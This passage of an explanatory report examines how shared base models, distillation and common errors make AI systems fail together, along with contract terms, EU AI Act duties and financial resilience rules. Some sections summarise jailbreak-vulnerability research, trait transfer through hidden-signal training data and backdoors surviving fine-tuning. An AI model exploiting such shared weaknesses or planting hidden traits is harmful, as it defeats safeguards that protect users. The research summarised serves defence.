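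Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms chose independently, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, the figure was around 20%. If all the firms used the same model, it would be 75%. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so not every exclusion was a mistake.

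Shared errors also weaken automatic checking. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns of a similar problem when one organisation runs several agents built on similar models. The same input can make all of them fail, and agents that review each other's work may reinforce an error instead of catching it.

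### Hard questions or common flaws

Using random guessing as the baseline for agreement can make unrelated models look connected. Exam writers design some wrong answers to be tempting, so two models with nothing in common might still choose the same one. Differences in question difficulty also raise agreement. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent and all questions were equally hard, both would be right or both wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. But if half the questions are so easy that neither model ever misses one, and each model gets 60% of the rest right, that figure rises to 76% without any connection between the models.

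Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, re-examined the two sets of questions that Kim and colleagues had used. They estimated each question's difficulty and each model's ability, then measured how much the models agreed beyond what difficulty and ability explained. Most of the apparent correlations shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models the correlation became slightly negative.

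The correction has a weakness. The researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' answers, so if every model has the same flaw, the questions it affects just look hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated, even though they probably share designs and training data. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the closed models in the larger study had little in common or so much in common that the method could not detect it.

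Toups and colleagues found some evidence for both explanations. The systems they studied failed together more often on face pictures that human labellers disagreed about, but they also failed together on some that people found easy. Difficulty alone would explain all the shared failures only if about a quarter of the cases were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average.

When every system fails a customer, the cause makes no difference to the customer, but it affects what an operator should do. If two models misread an invoice because the scan is illegible, a third will probably misread it too, and the operator needs a better scan. If they misread it because they were trained on similar data, a model trained on different data might help.

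### 161 base models

Many downloadable models share a base model. Ma and colleagues traced 98,436 of the 109,211 models in their study (90.1%) back to 161 base models, an average of about 600 descendants each. Most chains of fine-tuning had only one or two steps, but the longest had 40. An operator could compare ten models with different names and uploaders without noticing that they all came from the same base model.

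The 90.1% figure probably overstates the concentration on the hub as a whole because of how the researchers collected the models. It also counts models rather than use, and many of the 109,211 models may have hardly any users.

Models derived from the same base model can share its flaws, but they don't always. They normally keep its tokenizer and most of what it learned, and they can keep a backdoor too. Fine-tuning can remove some flaws and add others, as Bommasani and colleagues' mixed results suggest. A flaw that nobody knew to look for is more likely to survive than one that each fine-tuner had a reason to fix.

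### Flaws passed on through distillation

Distillation can also spread flaws between models with different ancestors, as with the insecure code that CrowdStrike found in a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measured how much models share weaknesses to attacks that make them comply with harmful requests. They estimated how many different attacks it would take to defeat every model in a group. A low number means the models share weaknesses. They then trained all the models on answers from DeepSeek-R1, trained them again on answers from Claude Opus, and repeated the measurement each time.

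| Group | Before training | After DeepSeek-R1 answers | After Claude Opus answers as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 attacks | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama model | 3.3 attacks | 3.1 | 1.7 |

By the end, an attacker needed 29% fewer attacks for the more varied group and 47% fewer for the less varied one. Part of this drop may not come from sharing a teacher, since fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards by itself. But the models became more alike faster than they became weaker. In a third group of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to defeat 85% of the group fell by 15.0%, while the models' average resistance to attack fell by only 5.3%. Testing each model separately would have missed most of the change. The attack counts are estimates, because a better search might find attacks that work on more models at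 once.

A model can inherit traits from training data that contains no visible sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a student model on the lists. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. A student could also pick up harmful tendencies this way.

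The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student started from different base models. If they start from the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights towards the teacher's, so the student picks up other traits too. Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to explain the results of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, whose student models mostly had different origins from their teachers. Those models more probably learned from the content or style of the answers.

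If the hypothetical insurer uses one model to write training examples for another, its staff can read the examples and remove visible errors. But if both models come from the same base, reading the examples might not reveal everything the second model will learn from them.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, has two chapters on systemic risks, which cover the labour market and human autonomy. It has no chapter devoted to failures that many users of one model share.

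### When a shared model is better

Raghavan, who helped to prove the 2021 result, has since defended shared algorithms against many of their critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that monoculture does not leave more people without work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will remain jobless whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Separate algorithms change who those ten are, but they do not guarantee a fairer outcome, because a candidate whom every firm ranks second can still end up without a job.

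Kim and colleagues' simulation supports part of this argument. When each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of sending out many applications. When firms chose randomly and independently, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find work as someone who applied to one. When firms shared a model, they were only about twice as likely.

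The argument holds only when the number of places is fixed. A lender can usually accept everyone who meets its standard, so wrongly rejecting a good applicant does not free up a loan for someone else. The same is true of valid insurance claims and medical diagnoses. In these cases, shared errors do increase the number of people whom every organisation fails.

Hedden and Raghavan also point out that bias may be easier to find and remove when all the decisions come from one algorithm. Testers can examine one model much more thoroughly than a hundred, and a provider can repair a hosted model for all its customers at once, as Anthropic did in 2025. This advantage is much weaker for downloaded models, because nobody can repair the copies that operators already have. A bad update to a shared model also reaches everyone at once.

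Insisting on variety may also mean accepting worse models. Suppose the three lenders could share a model that wrongly rejects only 2% of applicants, instead of using separate models that each wrongly reject 5%:

| | One shared model | Three separate models, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections at each lender | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| People whom all three wrongly reject | 2,000 | 12 or 13 |

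The shared model is better for someone who applies to only one lender, but people who have time to try all three do better when the lenders use separate models. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, firms hired the best people when each used the latest model from a different company. These models had more errors in common than randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

Using different models does not always reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier work showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people. Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms combine information better when a shared algorithm is no more accurate than each of them, and that a single algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate over unfamiliar ones. They suggest combining several algorithms into one that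 everybody uses, which could do at least as well as using them separately, but they are unsure whether this is practical.

### Counting shared errors before choosing a backup

The insurer already has 3,000 labelled claims, so it can directly measure how much its two candidate models' errors overlap. Suppose its main model and a possible backup each get 150 of the claims wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.05 × 0.05 × 3,000 = 7.5 claims. If both are wrong on 75, H is 75 / 7.5 = 10.

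The insurer might run both models on every claim and send those on which they disagree to a handler. If the models put those 75 claims in the same wrong queues, this check would catch only half of the main model's errors. A slightly less accurate backup that shared only 20 errors with the main model would catch 130 of the 150. It would also produce more false alarms, so the insurer has to weigh the handlers' time against the cost of the errors.

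Handlers should then read the 75 claims. If most are smudged scans that people also struggle to read, the insurer should ask claimants for better copies before it pays for another model. If the handlers find the claims easy, the models more likely share a flaw, and the insurer could try a backup with a different base model and a different teacher, as far as the developers disclose them. Handlers should also check a random sample of the claims on which both models agree, since comparing the models can't reveal an error they share.

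## Who is responsible when a third-party model fails

Suppose a random check shows that the insurer lost €120,000 over two months by paying 600 invalid claims. The provider of the rented model may have changed a filter, or the downloaded invoice model may be misreading a new kind of dental bill. The insurer has to find out which at its own expense, without the provider's internal records or the training data of either model.

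The insurer's customers have lost nothing in this case. If the models had delayed valid claims instead, the insurer would still have owed customers whatever was due under their policies, because those obligations don't depend on the software it uses.

### What the contracts cover

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must evaluate whether the model's answers suit its purpose and whether people should review them. Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and does not promise that the answers are accurate. A customer that never ran an acceptance test has therefore neglected a contractual duty, and even one that did has no claim merely because the model made mistakes.

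The terms also cap damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. At five cents per claim, the insurer would have paid €10,000 in fees over the year, so it could recover at most a twelfth of its loss. To recover anything, it would have to show that Anthropic broke the contract, and the dispute would go to an arbitrator in Dublin if the two sides could not settle. An insurer that rents the model through a cloud platform may have agreed to the platform's terms instead, so it should check which terms apply.

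Intellectual property is the main exception. If an author sues a paying customer over Claude's training data or answers, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay any damages, and the cap does not apply. This protection does not cover claims arising from the customer's own data or from combining Claude with other technology. For preview products, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability to $1,000 or the year's fees, whichever is lower, and offer no indemnity. OpenAI's *Service Terms* also exclude previews from indemnity.

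If the downloaded invoice model fails, the insurer has almost nobody to claim against. MIT and Apache 2.0, two common licences for open-weight models, let anyone use a model for free but disclaim all warranties and, as far as the law allows, all liability. The two strangers who modified the model may also be anonymous.

| | Rented model, on Anthropic's terms | Downloaded model, under MIT or Apache 2.0 |
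|---|---|---|
| Promise of accuracy | None | None |
| Most the insurer could recover for wrong answers | The last 12 months' fees | Normally nothing |
| Copyright claim by an outsider | Anthropic defends and pays, with exceptions | The insurer pays |
| Notice before the model's behaviour changes | No set period | Not needed, since the insurer holds the file |

Anthropic gives 30 days' notice before it raises prices, changes the terms or ends a contract for its own convenience. It can suspend the service sooner if the law prohibits it, if a supplier cuts Anthropic off, or if providing it would become materially more expensive. Anthropic is not liable for the consequences of such a suspension. A customer who lost access in the June 2026 withdrawal would probably have had no claim under these terms.

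The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* goes slightly further on product changes by promising to email customers if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do. A new filter that makes a few more claims go wrong might not qualify. OpenAI's older *Business Terms*, which seem to date from 2023, warranted that the service would match its documentation in all important respects. Providers can therefore offer more than "as is" terms, but such a warranty helps only if the documentation describes the behaviour that went wrong.

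### Terms that discourage outside testing

An operator that cannot get information from a developer might rely on independent tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. Only Cohere's terms banned benchmarking by name. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI had broader clauses against using the service to build a competing product. Cohere also had the highest percentage score for disclosure, so a company can disclose a lot about its models and still restrict outside testing.

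The count treats an explicit ban and a vague clause as equally restrictive, which probably overstates the problem for ordinary customers. The insurer is not building a rival to Claude, and Anthropic's terms require the insurer to evaluate Claude's answers. The clauses matter more to researchers and competitors, whose published results the insurer may use to draw up a shortlist. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports listed benchmarking among the reasons. Inference hosts can have similar terms, such as Together AI's ban on "competitive analysis or benchmarking", which could be read to cover the equality tests described earlier.

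Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, notify the provider and have no commercial motive. The last condition could exclude an insurer that is choosing a supplier, or a consultancy that tests models for several insurers.

### What EU law requires developers to disclose

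Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their own legal duties, but the developer can still protect its trade secrets.

*Annex XII* of the Act lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, licence, architecture and number of weights, the largest input it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. The insurer could learn that its rented model was trained partly on licensed medical text. The list does not include accuracy by language, overlap with benchmarks or a log of filter changes. Developers must also record how they tested the model and what they found. They must give these records to regulators who request them, but do not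 have to give them to customers.

Developers of open-weight models are often exempt from both kinds of documentation, but they still have to publish the summary of training content and have a copyright policy. To qualify, they must license the model so that anyone can use, modify and share it, and publish its weights and information about its design and use. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a developer loses the exemption by charging for commercial use. The exemption also excludes the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

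Somebody who modifies a model seldom takes on the developer's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at one-third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ operations, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at six operations per weight per token. If the insurer fine-tunes a model with eight billion weights on 10,000 invoices of 1,000 tokens each, it uses:

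6 × 8,000,000,000 × 10,000,000 = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

The threshold is about 70,000 times higher, and even a company that crossed it would have to document only its own changes. The Commission intended this result. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a spokesperson saying that companies making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened".

The rule is reasonable for each modifier, but it is quite possible that nobody owes the insurer any documentation for its invoice model. The base model's developer may be exempt because the model is open, the stranger who fine-tuned it was almost certainly below the threshold, and the person who quantized it may have done no training at all.

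### When the operator becomes the responsible company

The AI Act has stricter rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. In insurance, these are systems that assess risks or set prices for life and health policies, so a system that sorts claims probably does not count. In the Act, "provider" means the company responsible for a system, rather than one that sells access to a model. The provider of a high-risk system must document it, manage its risks and show that it meets the legal requirements before use.

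Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, an operator takes over this role if it puts its name on somebody else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. If the insurer bought a general-purpose assistant and adapted it to set health premiums, it would become responsible for the whole system, including the parts it cannot inspect. An operator that builds a system around a bare model is responsible for that system in any case. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* adds that the model's developer keeps its own duties unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market, so a European operator should check for such an exclusion before downloading a model.

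In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended these rules. It specifies what the original company must give an operator that takes over a system, including technical documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A company that breaks this duty can now be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the original company can avoid the duty by clearly specifying, for example in its terms, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

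The amended Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the company responsible for a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model for it. The agreement must set out what information and technical access the supplier will provide. Free open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. An operator could negotiate such an agreement with a developer but hardly with an anonymous account on a model hub, so the rule is a strong reason not to use a stranger's derivative in a high-risk system.

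The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25:

| Rule | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Developers of new general-purpose models must document them for operators | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission can fine these developers | 2 August 2026 |
| Developers must comply for models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as pricing health insurance | 2 December 2027 |
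| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

If a private company's high-risk system is already in use when the rules start to apply, it is exempt until its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether switching to a new model counts as such a change. If it does, the exemption will be short for operators of hosted models, since many of these models last a year or less.

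None of this would get the insurer its €120,000 back. The Act lets authorities fine a developer, but it does not make the developer compensate customers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. However, it lets individuals claim compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost data, and does not cover a company's financial losses.

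### Rules for banks and insurers

Financial rules affect the insurer sooner. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) explains that DORA treats an AI system supporting a financial service like any other information technology. The firm has to test the system, report serious incidents and oversee the supplier. If the supplier supports a critical function, DORA also requires an exit plan, an assessment of how heavily the firm depends on that supplier, and a contract that keeps the service running during a transition. Anthropic's standard terms let it leave with 30 days' notice, which may not give an insurer enough time, so an insurer that considers claims handling critical would have to negotiate better terms.

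British rules require a bank or insurer to identify its important services, decide how much disruption each can tolerate, and stay within that limit even in severe but plausible conditions. The Treasury can also designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the financial system, which allows regulators to set requirements for the supplier directly. This addresses a risk that individual firms cannot see, because an insurer does not know how many of its competitors rent the same model. Shelby reports that commentators expect the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud companies. Insurers that use a designated supplier would still be responsible for their own services.

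American bank supervisors said in their 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, that they expected banks to validate a vendor's model even if the vendor kept its design secret, and to have a plan in case the vendor stopped supporting it.

### Does AI fall outside resilience rules?

Shelby argues that financial firms manage AI under two unconnected sets of rules. Rules on trustworthy AI, such as the AI Act, cover whether a system is accurate, fair and well documented. Resilience rules cover whether a service can continue when something fails. In many firms, different departments handle the two, so a model can pass every check for fairness and accuracy while the firm has no way to manage without it.

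Resilience limits usually specify how long a service can be down, but the insurer's claims system answered every request on time for two months while paying invalid claims. Shelby recommends setting limits in advance for errors as well as outages. The insurer could reuse its 0.5% limit on wrongful payments and switch to manual sorting when a regular sample of claims exceeds it. Shelby does not accept a fallback that is only documented, so the insurer would also need trained staff who practise manual sorting.

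British supervisors consider AI covered by their existing rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) says its resilience rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology, and it does not plan AI-specific ones. Shelby agrees that the law covers AI, so the gap is in how firms apply it. It is unclear how common this gap is, because Shelby gives no figures on how many firms leave AI out of their resilience plans. Shelby also concedes that errors are much harder to monitor in a model that a firm can reach only through an API.

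In May 2026 the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury warned in a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience that the most advanced models could already outperform skilled human hackers at lower cost. They called on firms to fix software flaws, oversee suppliers and prepare for recovery, but added no new rules. For a firm that downloads models, overseeing suppliers would reasonably include the checks on hashes, signatures and templates described earlier, though the hub and the uploaders are not suppliers in the usual contractual sense.

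### Do these duties favour large companies?

Critics of such rules complain that small operators, unlike large suppliers, cannot afford lawyers and compliance staff. Testing costs support the complaint, because the number of claims needed for an acceptance test depends on the error rate the insurer wants to rule out, not on how many claims it handles. Labelling 3,000 claims takes 300 hours, which is about five seconds for each of the insurer's 200,000 yearly claims, but 54 seconds per claim for an insurer with 20,000 a year. Large banks can also negotiate for audit rights and longer notice, while a small firm usually has to accept the standard terms. If only the largest suppliers can sign the contracts that financial rules require, those rules may also increase the dependence on a few companies that they are meant to reduce.

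The EU accepted part of this argument in 2026. In an amending regulation, it acknowledged that compliance was more burdensome than expected and allowed small and medium-sized companies to file simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems. This reduces paperwork but does not give small operators any more information about the models they bought.

The complaint is weaker against duties on developers. A developer can write its documentation once for thousands of customers. Without it, each customer has to run its own experiments and may still not find the information it needs. Exempting open-weight developers therefore helps small developers partly by shifting work to small operators.
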